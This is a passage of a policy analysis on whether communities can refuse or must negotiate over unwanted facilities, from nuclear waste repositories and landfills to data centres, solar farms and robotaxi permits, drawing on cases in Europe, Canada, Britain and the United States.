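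The bargaining power that a right to withdraw gives a town changes over time. If a project would make the developer $100 million in this town and $60 million at another site, the developer will pay at most $40 million to build in this town. Once it has spent $30 million on studies that it would have to repeat elsewhere, it will pay up to $70 million. The town therefore has the most bargaining power just before the right expires, and loses it when the right expires. Developers have a reason to leave awkward details until after that date, so a town should get every important promise into an enforceable contract before it.

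Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, warn that sponsors may feel they are "being held hostage" when only one community is left. They advise keeping several sites under consideration until the end, which limits what any one town can demand but also spares it the stigma of being the only candidate.

### Finland, Sweden and Canada

Finland gives municipalities an absolute veto over nuclear waste repositories. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government cannot approve a repository in principle unless the local council supports it. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's nuclear utilities, studied four municipalities and chose Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station. The council voted 20–7 in favour in January 2000, and the national parliament ratified the government's approval by 159 votes to 3 in May 2001.

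Swedish municipalities can veto a nuclear-waste facility. The government can override the veto if the facility is vital to the nation and no willing municipality has a suitable site, but it has not needed to. SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, began by looking for volunteers. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both, although it could have waited for the government to act. SKB eventually chose Östhammar, which has the Forsmark nuclear power station. Östhammar's council voted 38–7 in favour in October 2020, and the government approved the repository in January 2022.

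Local approval of the nuclear waste repository was 84%, according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*, and 39 of 49 elected local officials decided they did not need another referendum. Åsa Lindstrand, one of the remaining opponents, still wanted one and thought people were simply tired. The survey and the council vote together are strong evidence of consent, but a referendum would have made it harder to argue that residents had merely stopped objecting.

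In Canada, communities' power to refuse a nuclear waste repository came from a promise rather than a statute. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear industry funds, said that it would build only where it had willing hosts. Its search started in 2010 with 22 interested communities. In April 2024, 77% of those who voted in Ignace, a small town in northwestern Ontario, were in favour, and the council agreed in July. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November to continue, and the organization chose the two communities' area later that month. The First Nation described its vote as agreement to detailed studies of the site, not approval of the repository, and it will carry out its own regulatory review.

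Even with a promise to seek willing hosts, someone must decide which communities count as hosts. The repository site is outside Ignace's boundaries, about 40 kilometres away. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because the organization had not treated it as a host. In South Bruce, the other finalist, only 51.2% of voters had voted to host the repository.

### Britain's right to withdraw

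An earlier British search for a place to bury nuclear waste needed the agreement of both borough and county councils. It ended in January 2013 when Cumbria County Council voted 7–3 to stop, even though the borough councils of Copeland and Allerdale voted to continue. Copeland is home to Sellafield, Britain's main nuclear-waste site.

The government's 2018 policy for England lets a community join a partnership with the developer, now called Nuclear Waste Services, and receive money while it studies the project. The main local councils in the partnership can withdraw the community at any time until a "test of public support", which may be a referendum, a formal consultation or a representative poll. If the result is negative, the project cannot go ahead there. If it is positive, the right of withdrawal ends and the developer can apply for permission to build.

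Councils have used the right to withdraw. East Riding of Yorkshire Council withdrew South Holderness in February 2024, only weeks after the proposal became public, and Lincolnshire County Council withdrew Theddlethorpe in June 2025. An easy exit meant that South Holderness could leave before anybody could have learned much about its geology or the likely terms, but without one, few councils would risk starting a conversation. Laws and Susskind make the same point when they advise treating an expression of interest as an invitation to negotiate, not a commitment.

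The British test is a weak guarantee of consent because councils may choose a consultation or a poll instead of a referendum. They also decide when to hold it, which may be many years before residents know how the repository would operate.

### Yucca Mountain

In the United States, a 1982 law let the governor of a state chosen for a nuclear waste repository veto the choice, but Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in each house. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only site to be considered, so the government had no alternative site when Governor Kenny Guinn objected in April 2002. The House voted 306–117 to override him in May, and the Senate followed in July after a 60–39 vote to take up the measure.

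The override settled the legal question, but the repository was never built. Worsfold (2024), in *Best Practices for Consent-Based Siting of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, attributes the project's failure mainly to resistance from Nevada, the Western Shoshone and others, who used lawsuits as well as protest. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, when Nevada senator Harry Reid, a determined opponent, was Senate majority leader. The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* puts federal spending on the project at more than $13 billion.

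Overriding a community may work when it has fewer resources than Nevada, which had a governor, money for lawyers and one of the most powerful politicians in Washington. A Texas county that loses a dispute over a data centre has none of these, and the developer needs a few years without interruption rather than several decades.

In 2012 a presidential commission recommended a consent-based approach to siting nuclear waste facilities that would let communities refuse. In 2023 the Department of Energy chose 13 groups to lead discussions about consent, but Worsfold notes that it was not yet looking for hosts. The department later dropped the term "consent-based", and in January 2026 it invited states to express interest in hosting "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which could include waste disposal. Consent remains a policy that each administration can redefine, and communities still have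 no general statutory right to refuse.

States can also find it hard to challenge private projects. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Texas could not contest a federal licence for a private waste storage site in the state because it had not been a party to the licensing proceeding.

### Switzerland removes a veto

Nagra, the company that Switzerland's waste producers created to dispose of radioactive waste, needed a site for low- and intermediate-level waste. In late 1985 the government of Nidwalden, a canton of about 40,000 people, invited Nagra to explore Mount Wellenberg without consulting the cantonal parliament or the public. Opponents campaigned successfully for a law that gave the canton's voters a veto, according to *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a study of the dispute.

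Voters used their veto in 1995, when 52% rejected the repository on a turnout of 72.2%. Wolfenschiessen, the proposed host municipality, voted 55.3% in favour, although a 1993 survey there had found that an offer of payment reduced support. In neighbouring Dallenwil and Oberdorf, more than 60% voted no. Dallenwil's residents expected traffic and construction noise, but Nagra had focused its information and negotiations on Wolfenschiessen and had promised Dallenwil's residents no money. Engelberg, which also borders Wolfenschiessen but belongs to another canton, had no vote.

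Wolfenschiessen had accepted the project, but the wider cantonal electorate stopped it, the reverse of what happened in the Florida Keys mosquito votes. The cantonal veto protected the neighbours but took the decision away from the host community.

Nagra and the cantonal government treated the narrow result as a reason to improve the project. They asked voters to approve only an exploratory tunnel, promised that workers could monitor and retrieve the waste, and set conditions for abandoning the site. They extended compensation to every municipality in the canton and to Engelberg, but still heavily favoured Wolfenschiessen. The canton also appointed a group of experts with differing views.

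In 2002 the voters refused again, with 57.5% against. Wolfenschiessen was still in favour (55.6%), and Dallenwil was still strongly against (62.9%). In a 2007 survey of 532 residents, only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 said they had voted yes in 2002. People may not remember old votes accurately, but the results in the two municipalities also suggest few changed their minds.

*Technical safety vs. public involvement?* offers several explanations but could not test them. Some voters saw the second vote as an affront to the first. The canton's expert group had criticised Nagra for considering only one site, which helped the opposition. Social pressure also mattered in such a small place. One opponent told the researchers they had doubts they could not express in public because friends and business contacts would not understand.

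The national parliament then removed the cantonal veto in a new Nuclear Energy Act, passed in 2003 and in force from 2005. The government must still consult the cantons, but voters can make the final decision in a nationwide referendum. The government designed a new multi-stage search, and in September 2022 Nagra chose Nördlich Lägern, a region of the canton of Zurich near the German border, from three candidates. Swissinfo reported that a national vote was about ten years away and that construction should start in 2045.

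How much legitimacy survived is debatable. Parliament had the authority to change the law and did so long before Nagra chose the new site, so it was not simply overruling Nördlich Lägern. Nagra also compared several regions this time. Residents and officials have met for years in a local observers' group, where opponents have often had their suggestions adopted. Nagra did not return to Wellenberg, so Nidwalden's voters got the outcome they had voted for.

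However, Switzerland changed the rules after Nidwalden's voters had used them to say no, and residents of Nördlich Lägern never had the same power. In a non-binding vote there in the 1980s, 104 people opposed an exploratory dig and two supported it. "Here democracy was cancelled," Werner Ebnöther, a local opponent, told Swissinfo. He expects most Swiss voters to be glad that the repository is not near them. The region's votes will be a tiny share of the national total, and Germans across the border will not be able to vote.

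A national referendum can authorise the repository but cannot show that its neighbours consent. The Swiss process can still meet much of the weaker standard for decisions that a community cannot block, because it gives early notice, some influence and reasons that outsiders can examine. Low local concern is poor evidence of consent. Only 8% of people in the region said in 2018 that they were "very concerned", but they did not yet know that Nagra would choose their region.

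Removing the veto also makes later promises less credible. A community given an "absolute" veto now has to consider whether the legislature would take the veto away after the community first uses it.

### The Facility Siting Credo and its test

Siting specialists in North America had tried to turn such experience into general advice. At a workshop in 1989–90 organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, they drew up the Facility Siting Credo. Laws and Susskind list 13 guidelines, and the later version has 14. The main ones are:

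- *Need.* Get agreement that the present situation is unacceptable before proposing a facility.
- *Participation.* Involve all affected groups, work to earn their trust and seek consensus.
- *Choice of site.* Look for volunteers, consider letting them compete and keep several options open.
- *Protection.* Guarantee strict safety standards, and agree in advance what will happen if something goes wrong.
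- *Fairness.* Compensate for all remaining harm, make the host better off overall and avoid putting many unpopular facilities in one place.
- *Time.* Set realistic deadlines.

Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993), in *Siting Noxious Facilities*, tested the Credo on 29 successful and unsuccessful attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. People involved in each case answered a questionnaire about whether the process had followed the guidelines, and the researchers compared their answers with an independent judgement of the outcome. Siting was more likely to succeed when the developer and community trusted each other, and when the community believed the design was appropriate and met its needs. Public participation also mattered, particularly where it encouraged that belief, and the researchers considered it promising to let communities volunteer as hosts.

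The results are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. With only 29 cases and 14 guidelines that tend to occur together, it is difficult to tell which guideline affected the outcome. People may also remember more trust than there was if the process ended in agreement. And if success means getting a facility approved, a community that rightly refused a dangerous design counts as a failure.

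The Credo's first step, persuading residents that doing nothing is unacceptable, is the hardest to apply to AI. Nuclear waste has to go somewhere, but residents of a town that refuses a data centre can go on using AI, so a developer may struggle to make that case.

The repository cases are also limited as evidence because there are few of them, and the countries that gave communities a veto differ from the others in many other ways, including how much people trust the government. Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with nuclear power for decades, and many residents worked in the industry or knew someone who did. Storuman and Malå had no such history and refused. Ignace agreed despite having no nuclear plant, so familiarity is not essential, but this is only one case.

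Time is probably the biggest difference between siting a nuclear waste repository and siting a data centre. Canada took 14 years to choose a site, and Finland took about as long from its first studies to Eurajoki's vote. Most data centre developers would leave long before then. The two cases show that something very few people want nearby can be built even when a community has the power to refuse it, but not that this power caused anyone to agree or that a faster version would work.

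### When every municipality has a veto

A repository needs only one host or a few, but a robotaxi service may need permission across a whole region. If ten municipalities each approve independently with probability 0.8, the probability that all ten approve is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. A service that each municipality is likely to accept would therefore usually fail to get unanimous approval. For an even chance of unanimity, each municipality would need to approve with probability of about 0.93.

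The calculation exaggerates the problem in two ways. First, councils look at the same safety record and at each other's decisions, so they are likely to approve or refuse together. If they always agreed, the chance of unanimous approval would be 0.8. Second, a robotaxi company doesn't need all ten approvals to start. The chance that at least eight councils approve is about 0.68, even if they decide independently.

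However, the service's usefulness depends on which eight municipalities approve. If it makes sense only when it covers both the city centre and the airport, and these are in different municipalities, the chance that both approve is 0.64, whatever the others decide. A refusal in the middle of the region could also force long detours.

Several vetoes also make bargaining harder. Suppose the service is worth $100 million to the company, and each of the ten municipalities would accept $5 million in payments or improvements. A deal costing $50 million would suit everyone. But each municipality the company needs may hold out for more. If all ten demand $15 million each, the total is $150 million and the service never starts.

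Giving one regional body the veto avoids both problems, but it lets the region outvote a municipality that has a particular reason to object. Another option is to let each municipality exclude the service from its own streets but not stop it elsewhere. This works less well for a municipality that every route to the airport must cross.

### Britain's consent requirement for robotaxis

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives local bodies in Great Britain a power that cities in Texas or California do not have. The national government grants permits for automated passenger services, but under section 85 it may not permit a service that resembles a taxi or private hire car (one that passengers must book in advance) without the consent of each authority that licenses taxis in the area. In London that authority is Transport for London. Bus-like services need a similar consent where a public body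 controls the bus network.

In England the procedure has four main steps, which the government explains in its guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026):

1. The company is encouraged to discuss its plans with the local authority and can change them in response.
2. It applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which assesses the application and asks the authority for consent in writing.
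3. The authority has six weeks to answer yes or no. If it says no, it must give written reasons.
4. If the authority consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit. If the authority refuses, the application ends.

A council that does not reply by the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, is treated as having consented. This prevents a council from blocking a service by ignoring it, but a small council with one licensing officer could lose its veto by replying late. The government must also consult the emergency services and road authorities that a permit would substantially affect, but they have no veto.

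The Act lists no grounds for refusal. The guidance suggests an authority might consider its transport policies, the number of vehicles, where they would operate, what they would do between trips and whether the service would be accessible. An authority does not have to assess whether the vehicles can drive safely, because national agencies do that. A refusal based mainly on driving ability might therefore be easier to challenge than one based on congestion. The Act creates no specific right of appeal against a refusal, but a company can dispute it in other ways.

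Section 85 gives the national government no power to override a reasoned refusal, so the veto is absolute under present law. It ends once TfL consents, because TfL cannot withdraw its consent, and the DVSA handles monitoring and enforcement. Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told a committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, quotes this remark and doubts whether anyone could enforce the conditions that TfL negotiates.

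Some of the conditions TfL sets for its consent may be easier to enforce than others. A permit must state the area, the vehicles and the period it covers, and a company that wants to add vehicles later must ask for TfL's consent again. TfL could therefore tell a company that it will refuse any application for more than, say, 100 cars. Promises about sharing data with the city or serving wheelchair users are harder to enforce, because they bind the company only if the DVSA makes them conditions of the permit. If the DVSA later restricts or suspends a service, it must listen to TfL but does not need its agreement.

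Permits in the pilot phase will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert, and none can last more than five years. Short permits could give an authority another chance to refuse, but section 85 mentions only granting a permit, not renewing one.

The Act also has the problem of multiple vetoes. A service that crosses a boundary needs the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it carries passengers, even if it only drives them through. Greater Manchester's ten boroughs have each licensed their own taxis, so the calculation above would apply to a service covering the whole area. London avoids this because TfL decides for all 32 boroughs and the City of London, so a borough that objects has to persuade TfL.

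Nobody had tested the veto by late 2026. The permit scheme opened on May 15, but Wright reported that none of the three groups of companies planning services in London had formally applied by mid-October. Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers on September 3 outside this scheme. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed their vehicles as ordinary private hire cars, which must have a licensed driver who remains legally responsible.

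The veto has already affected how people behave. Waymo says it is ready to work with London "to earn its consent". A drivers' union, the IWGB, is campaigning for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, to refuse. It points out in its petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars*, that Khan and TfL's commissioner "have the power to say no". Drivers in a city without that power would have no local official to petition.

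In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argued that TfL should be able to grant the permits itself. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London, and noted that TfL had not said when it would publish its own guidance on consent. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the committee, 42% opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. Khan was also seeking more powers and had raised the possibility of capping the number of vehicles, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

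Given the survey results, TfL would have to explain to a sceptical public why it had approved an application, although the Act requires written reasons only for a refusal. The results don't settle how TfL should decide, since 29% of respondents expressed neither view and nobody had yet seen an application. The government plans to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027, and expects that companies will then need a permit for any passenger service without a responsible person in the driving seat. The committee wants ministers to use the new regulations to let TfL withdraw permits and limit fleets, which would give it continuing control over services after it approves them.

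## Compulsory negotiation without a veto

A legislature that is unwilling to give towns a veto can still require towns and developers to negotiate terms. If they fail to agree, a set procedure decides the terms. The town can no longer refuse the project, but it has a right to help shape it. Massachusetts passed such a law in 1980 and Wisconsin in 1981, both for waste facilities that towns had been rejecting. The Massachusetts law produced no facilities in its first twelve years, while Wisconsin's had produced agreements on at least two dozen landfills by 1991.

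### The Massachusetts law of 1980

The procedure is in the Massachusetts General Court's *Chapter 21D* (the General Court is the state's legislature). It applies only to hazardous waste and has five main steps:

1. *Notice.* The developer gives notice that it intends to build in a particular town, and a state council decides whether the proposal is "feasible and deserving".
2. *Committee.* Within 30 days the town's chief executive must set up a local assessment committee. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5*, it consists of five local officials, four residents (three of them from the area most affected) and up to four others, who may come from neighbouring towns. If the town does nothing, the state council appoints the committee itself.
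3. *Grants.* The committee can receive state money for technical advice and planning.
4. *Negotiation.* The committee and the developer negotiate a siting agreement on health, safety, the environment and compensation. A majority of the committee can direct the chief executive to sign it, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 13*, and the signed agreement binds the town.
5. *Arbitration.* Sixty days after the state accepts the developer's preliminary impact report, either side can tell the council that the talks have reached an impasse. If the council agrees, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 15* gives three arbitrators, or one whom both sides accept, 45 days to settle the disputed terms.

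Under Massachusetts regulations, a neighbouring town can also ask for arbitration if it is dissatisfied with the compensation the council awards it.

The law's terms did not let a town avoid an agreement. But Richman's *Mandating Negotiations to Solve the NIMBY Problem* reports that none of the five proposals made in the law's first twelve years reached construction.

One of these came from Clean Harbors, a waste company that wanted to add an incinerator to its site in an industrial part of Braintree, near Boston. It gave notice in May 1987, and by October the state had found the proposal feasible and deserving. In September 1989 the local committee withdrew from the negotiations and focused on fighting the project politically. The state's environment secretary asked the company for another impact study. Residents lobbied the candidates for governor, and by September 1990 all five opposed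 the incinerator. The state council, which had approved the project twice, then reversed itself, and Clean Harbors gave up without ever meeting the committee to negotiate.

Richman quotes an explanation by Michael O'Hare and Debra Sanderson, who studied the case. Many neighbours did not believe the process could lead to a result they would accept. State politicians gave nobody reason to think they would defend the process against local attack. The neighbours also could not understand the health issues, and state agencies did little to help them.

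The design made the second problem worse. The 60-day countdown to arbitration started only when the state accepted the impact report, so officials could postpone arbitration indefinitely by asking for more studies. Braintree could no longer legally refuse the project, but it still had enough political power to stop it. Its committee had little reason to bargain, because it could expect a better result from the governor's race than from any arbitrator.

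The act is still law, but in 1996 the legislature repealed section 4, which the state's negotiation regulations cite as their legal authority.

### The Wisconsin law of 1981

In Wisconsin, the state's Department of Natural Resources reviews the design and issues the licence, while the communities around the site negotiate about local effects. The Legislature wanted the law both to set aside "arbitrary or discriminatory" local obstruction and to turn neighbours' legitimate concerns into a legally binding document, though these purposes could easily conflict.

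The developer begins by asking every affected municipality which local rules apply to the site. According to the Wisconsin Waste Facility Siting Board's *Standard Notice*, a municipality is affected if it contains part of the site or has a boundary within 1,500 feet of the facility. Each affected municipality then has 60 days to appoint members to a joint local committee and pass a siting resolution stating that it intends to negotiate and, if necessary, arbitrate. If no municipality does this, the developer does not have to negotiate and no local rule applies to the facility.

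A host town appoints at least four members, and at least two more than the county and neighbouring municipalities combined. If the county appoints two members and three neighbouring towns appoint one each, the host appoints seven of the twelve. At most two of the host's members may be elected officials or municipal employees. All members must disclose their financial interests, and the public can attend the negotiations.

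Local rules in force at least 15 months before the developer's first filing with the state still apply, unless an agreement or arbitration award sets them aside. Newer rules apply only if the developer accepts them in an agreement. This prevents a town from banning a project as soon as it hears about it. If Texas had a similar law for data centres, the ban San Marcos adopted in June 2026 would not affect a developer that filed before mid-September 2027.

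A Wisconsin appeals court held in 1993 that an award may set aside only those local rules that arbitrarily or discriminatorily obstruct a facility, according to notes that the Wisconsin Legislature prints with the statute. A town with a reasonable, long-standing zoning rule may therefore have kept something close to a veto, so Wisconsin's record is not a pure test of bargaining without one.

The two sides may negotiate about anything except whether the facility is needed and whether to relax the state's requirements. The governing body of each host town on the committee must then approve the agreement. According to the Wisconsin Waste Facility Siting Board's *Negotiated Settlement*, if one refuses, the agreement is void and the parties can resume talks, bring in a mediator or go to arbitration. The Department of Natural Resources can also write agreed terms into the facility's operating plan,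 which puts them under state supervision.

Either side can ask for arbitration once the committee has existed for 120 days. The Wisconsin Waste Facility Siting Board's *Arbitration* lists eight subjects that an award may cover, and the facility's design capacity is not one of them. The eight include noise, smells, opening hours, traffic, screening, compensation for substantial economic effects, and up to $20,000 of the committee's costs.

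Wisconsin uses final-offer arbitration, in which the siting board must choose one side's last offer whole. The board consists of three heads of state departments or their representatives, two elected town officials and one elected county official. An award needs five of the six votes, so at least two of the local officials must support it. If the board cannot reach five votes, the governor chooses. The only permitted changes are deletions of items that arbitration may not cover or that conflict with the law's purposes. The award binds the municipalities without their approval, but binds the developer only if the developer builds and operates the facility.

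Both sides also face heavy penalties for refusing to take part. A developer that has no good reason for refusing to negotiate, or that misses the deadline for its final offer, is not allowed to build. A committee that does the same loses its right to negotiate, and the facility becomes exempt from every local rule. Braintree's committee faced no comparable penalty when it withdrew.

### A bargaining example

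Suppose a data centre is worth $20 million more to its developer on one site than on the next best one, and would do $8 million of harm to the town. The developer would pay up to $20 million, and a town free to refuse would accept anything above $8 million, so the two should easily reach a deal.

A deal becomes harder to reach if the developer offers promises instead of cash. If the town thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will keep them, promises that would cost the developer $10 million are worth $5 million to the town. The developer would have to promise more than $16 million for the town to come out ahead. If the town's confidence fell below 40%, no promise the developer could afford would be enough, even though both sides would gain from a deal the town believed in.

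A town that distrusts the developer can ask for money in advance, or for arrangements that make promises easier to enforce. The Wisconsin Waste Facility Siting Board's *Agreement*, which the board imposed as an arbitration award on a Madison landfill company and three local governments, includes in its exhibits such arrangements as an escrow agreement (a third party holds money until it is due), a standing committee and a schedule of annual payments.

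Without a veto, the town will get the data centre whether or not it agrees, so the lowest payment it will accept depends on what it expects to receive in arbitration rather than on the harm. Suppose both sides think that the arbitrators' idea of a fair payment is equally likely to be any figure from $6 million to $14 million, and that the arbitrators will choose whichever final offer is closer to it.

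| Developer offers | Town demands | Chance that the town wins | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $30 million | 0% | $2 million |
| $2 million | $14 million | 75% | $11 million |
| $6 million | $14 million | 50% | $10 million |

A town that demands $30 million is certain to lose, because even an arbitrator who favours $14 million would find the developer's $2 million closer. The town does best by cutting its demand to $14 million. The developer then saves $1 million on average by raising its offer to $6 million, after which neither side can gain by changing only its own figure. If arbitrators split the difference, as people often suspect they do, the town's original demand would have won it $16 million, so that system rewards extreme demands. Massachusetts law did less to discourage such demands because it let arbitrators set their own terms.

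The final offers in the example are still $8 million apart, but the two sides have reason to settle because arbitration is expensive and they dislike gambling on its result. If arbitration costs each side $1 million, the town expects to end up with $9 million and the developer expects to spend $11 million, so both prefer any settlement between those figures to arbitration.

This settlement covers the harm only because the arbitrators count all of it. If the law let them count only some kinds of harm, and they put a fair payment between $2 million and $6 million, the same reasoning would give a settlement of $3 million to $5 million. The town would sign it and still be worse off than without the data centre. When a community cannot refuse a project, the list of subjects open to arbitration matters more than the community's skill in bargaining.

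Choosing a whole offer also has a drawback, because the board cannot combine the good parts of each. For example, the town's offer might have sensible noise limits and an excessive payment, while the developer's has a fair payment and useless noise limits. The risk of losing everything may persuade both sides to write more balanced offers, but a small town without experienced lawyers is more likely to misjudge what to offer.

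### What Wisconsin communities obtained

In *Compensation for Risks*, Himmelberger and Ratick (1991) analysed negotiations over 24 Wisconsin landfills. After adjusting for each landfill's capacity, they found that communities received more compensation where a larger share of the capacity was reserved for their own use, where more residents were poor, and where a public facility accepted municipal waste. They found no statistically significant association between compensation and eight other factors, including the community's size and average income and whether the landfill was new or an expansion.

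Poorer areas did not settle for less, which is reassuring because critics of compensation often fear that they will. But 24 cases are too few to separate the effects of eleven factors reliably. The analysis also compares payments with the size of the landfill, not with the harm, so a poor town could have received more per tonne and still have been undercompensated.

*Negotiated compensation for solid-waste disposal facility siting* combined data from the agreements with a survey of developers. Compensation was substantially higher where communities were concerned about health risks, their public image, fairness or how the operator would run the site, but lower where they concentrated on transport and logistics. One possible reason is that a developer can solve a traffic problem by rerouting lorries, but has little except money to offer a town worried about its reputation. Communities that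 accepted free or cheaper waste disposal as part of the deal obtained more in total. Compensation also rose with landfill capacity, but less than proportionally.

The study credits Wisconsin with "unusual success" in siting solid-waste facilities. It measured success by the facilities developers built and the agreements communities signed, so it cannot show how many towns would have preferred no landfill. According to *'Bribes' work in Wisconsin*, an article in the trade magazine Waste Age, the agreements also cover matters unrelated to compensation, such as operating hours.

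### Why the two laws had different results

Wisconsin and Massachusetts were trying to build different kinds of facilities, so Wisconsin's results can't simply be credited to its penalties and final-offer arbitration. Every Massachusetts proposal was for hazardous waste. Wisconsin's law also covers hazardous waste, but the studies of its agreements deal only with solid waste. People know what a landfill is, and the town needs somewhere to put its own rubbish. Residents of Braintree, Massachusetts, were asked to accept an incinerator whose health effects experts disputed, to burn waste that would otherwise go as far as Alabama and Arizona.

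Many of Wisconsin's landfills were also expansions of existing ones or belonged to public bodies. The governing bodies of Dane County, a city, a town and a village all approved one recent agreement, which covers a planned landfill that the county owns. Unlike a private developer, a county that wants to build a landfill answers to many of the same voters as the town that will host it.

Richman compares Braintree with a dispute near Madison in 1992, when the waste company Browning-Ferris Industries (BFI) wanted to double the area of a landfill to 44 acres and start accepting municipal waste. Residents worried about traffic and smells, and the regional airport feared that municipal waste would attract birds to its runways. After six months of deadlock, BFI invoked the siting law. In February 1993 the parties completed an agreement that let BFI expand the landfill but not accept municipal waste.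 It also limited the landfill's height and the number of lorries, and set up a group in which neighbours could raise later problems.

Richman concludes that compulsory negotiation works for moderately difficult disputes such as landfills, but may not be enough for facilities with more uncertain effects. This is a reasonable reading of the two cases, though the Madison dispute is weaker evidence for the law than Richman suggests. The most vocal opponent was American Family Insurance, whose headquarters stood 4,700 feet from the planned expansion. It could afford to sue BFI, and few communities have an ally like that. The breakthrough came when both companies made concessions. Richman also thinks Madison would probably have been desperately short of landfill space without the law. But the state had forecast a shortage of space for municipal waste, which the agreement excluded, so the agreement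 can have helped only indirectly.

Political support may explain the different outcomes as much as the type of waste or the design does. Braintree's residents learned that they could get the state to abandon its own process. Wisconsin gave local officials half the seats on the board, which may have made its awards easier to defend. The need for landfills also gave governors less to gain by siding with opponents. With only two states to compare, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

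A data centre resembles both a landfill and a hazardous-waste incinerator. Its noise and water use are easier to measure than an incinerator's risks, which gives the parties something definite to negotiate. But the residents of a small town do not need a data centre nearby, and its developer can offer them nothing as useful as free waste disposal. Many residents doubt that anyone needs the data centre, and Wisconsin's law excludes that question from negotiation. Agreement will probably be harder to reach than it was for landfills.

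### State approval of solar and wind farms

Recent energy laws also require local benefits when the state overrides a local government, though they leave less to negotiate. California's Assembly Bill 205, passed in 2022, lets developers of large solar, wind and battery projects apply to the California Energy Commission, instead of the county, for a certificate that replaces local permits. To get the certificate, the developer must have a legally binding agreement with, or for the benefit of, one or more community organisations, and the commission must find that the project will bring a net economic benefit to the local government.

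The community organisation can be a trade union, a tribe or a charity instead of the county. This makes the requirement easy to meet, because if one group refuses, the developer can approach another. In the bargaining example, this would be like letting the developer choose which resident to negotiate with. The agreement may do some good, but it is weak evidence of what the people who live beside the project think.

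In June 2025 the commission approved its first project under the law, the 1,150-megawatt Darden solar farm in Fresno County. The developer committed about $2 million to the community over ten years, starting with a local advocacy organisation. Applying to the state does not guarantee approval. Shasta County had rejected another early applicant, Fountain Wind, in 2021, and in 2025 the commission's staff recommended that the state reject it too.

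Under Michigan's Public Act 233 of 2023, a developer must apply first to the local government if it has an ordinance no stricter than the state's standards. The developer can go to the state's Public Service Commission if the local government rejects a project that meets the standards or fails to decide in time. A developer that receives a state certificate must sign a host-community agreement and pay $2,000 for each megawatt of capacity in the municipality. If the municipality will not sign, the developer can instead make an agreement of at least equal value with community organisations.

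At Michigan's rate, the payment for a 100-megawatt solar farm would be $200,000. A fixed rate guarantees a small township some money without bargaining, but the rate is the same whether the solar farm surrounds a village or stands in empty fields. Darden's $2 million is close to the $2.3 million that Michigan's rate would give for a project of its size, so negotiating the sum did not obviously produce more money in California.

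Michigan's law also led to a dispute about who counts as a host. In October 2024 the Public Service Commission decided that only local governments with zoning authority over a site were "affected". Dozens of townships and counties appealed. Many Michigan townships leave zoning to their county, so under the commission's reading they could have a solar farm within their borders but no right to an agreement.

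Either law would be easy to adapt for data centres. A state copying West Virginia's override could require a binding agreement with the host county before it certified a project, and send any disputed terms to arbitration. Wisconsin's model would give the county more than California's or Michigan's, because it makes the local government the negotiating partner and lets the terms vary with the harm.

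### The procedure applied to a robotaxi permit

If a state that approves robotaxis adopted Wisconsin's procedure, a company would notify every city in its proposed service area. Each city would have 60 days to join a negotiating committee, which could include disabled riders, taxi drivers and firefighters. The state would judge whether the cars drove safely, while the committee would negotiate where cars wait, what data the city receives, how quickly the company moves a stalled car and how it serves wheelchair users. City traffic rules more than 15 months old would stay in force. If the talks failed, each side would submit a final offer, and the winning offer would become a condition of the state permit.

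If negotiation had been compulsory, Nashville would have heard about driverless cars from the company rather than from a newspaper, and Houston could have bargained for the wheelchair service that it lost in 2017. Attaching the negotiated terms to the permit would also avoid a weakness of the British system, in which Transport for London may struggle to enforce conditions after it consents.

Several parts of the design would not transfer easily. Wisconsin excludes a landfill's design capacity from arbitration, and the equivalent for robotaxis is fleet size. A city worried about congestion would probably want to bargain about that first. A legislature could allow bargaining over fleet size, but a company would object that a low enough cap would amount to a veto.

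Change over time is a bigger problem. A landfill operator usually knows where it will dig and roughly how long the site will last. Wisconsin lets the parties reopen terms if they both agree, if the original agreement or award provides for it, or if the landfill stays open past its planned closing date. A robotaxi company could double its fleet or start using freeways within a year. Its agreement would need to specify which changes reopen the negotiations, such as a 50% increase in the number of cars or a serious crash.

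There is also no single host town to hold the majority on the committee. If ten cities negotiated separately, the arbitrators might choose the company's offer in six and the city's in four, so the same car would operate under different terms every few miles. One regional committee would prevent this, but the largest city might dominate it, or the suburbs might outvote the city centre, where most of the cars drive.

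Robotaxis raise the question of whether to compensate drivers for lost income, which landfills did not. Wisconsin's arbitrators can award compensation "to any person" for substantial economic effects that result directly from the facility. Read literally, a similar clause would cover a taxi driver who lost half of their income to robotaxis. These claims could cost more than everything else in the agreement, and competitors do not normally have to compensate each other. The legislature would have to decide this in the statute, because leaving it to final-offer arbitration would turn every case into a gamble over one very large item.

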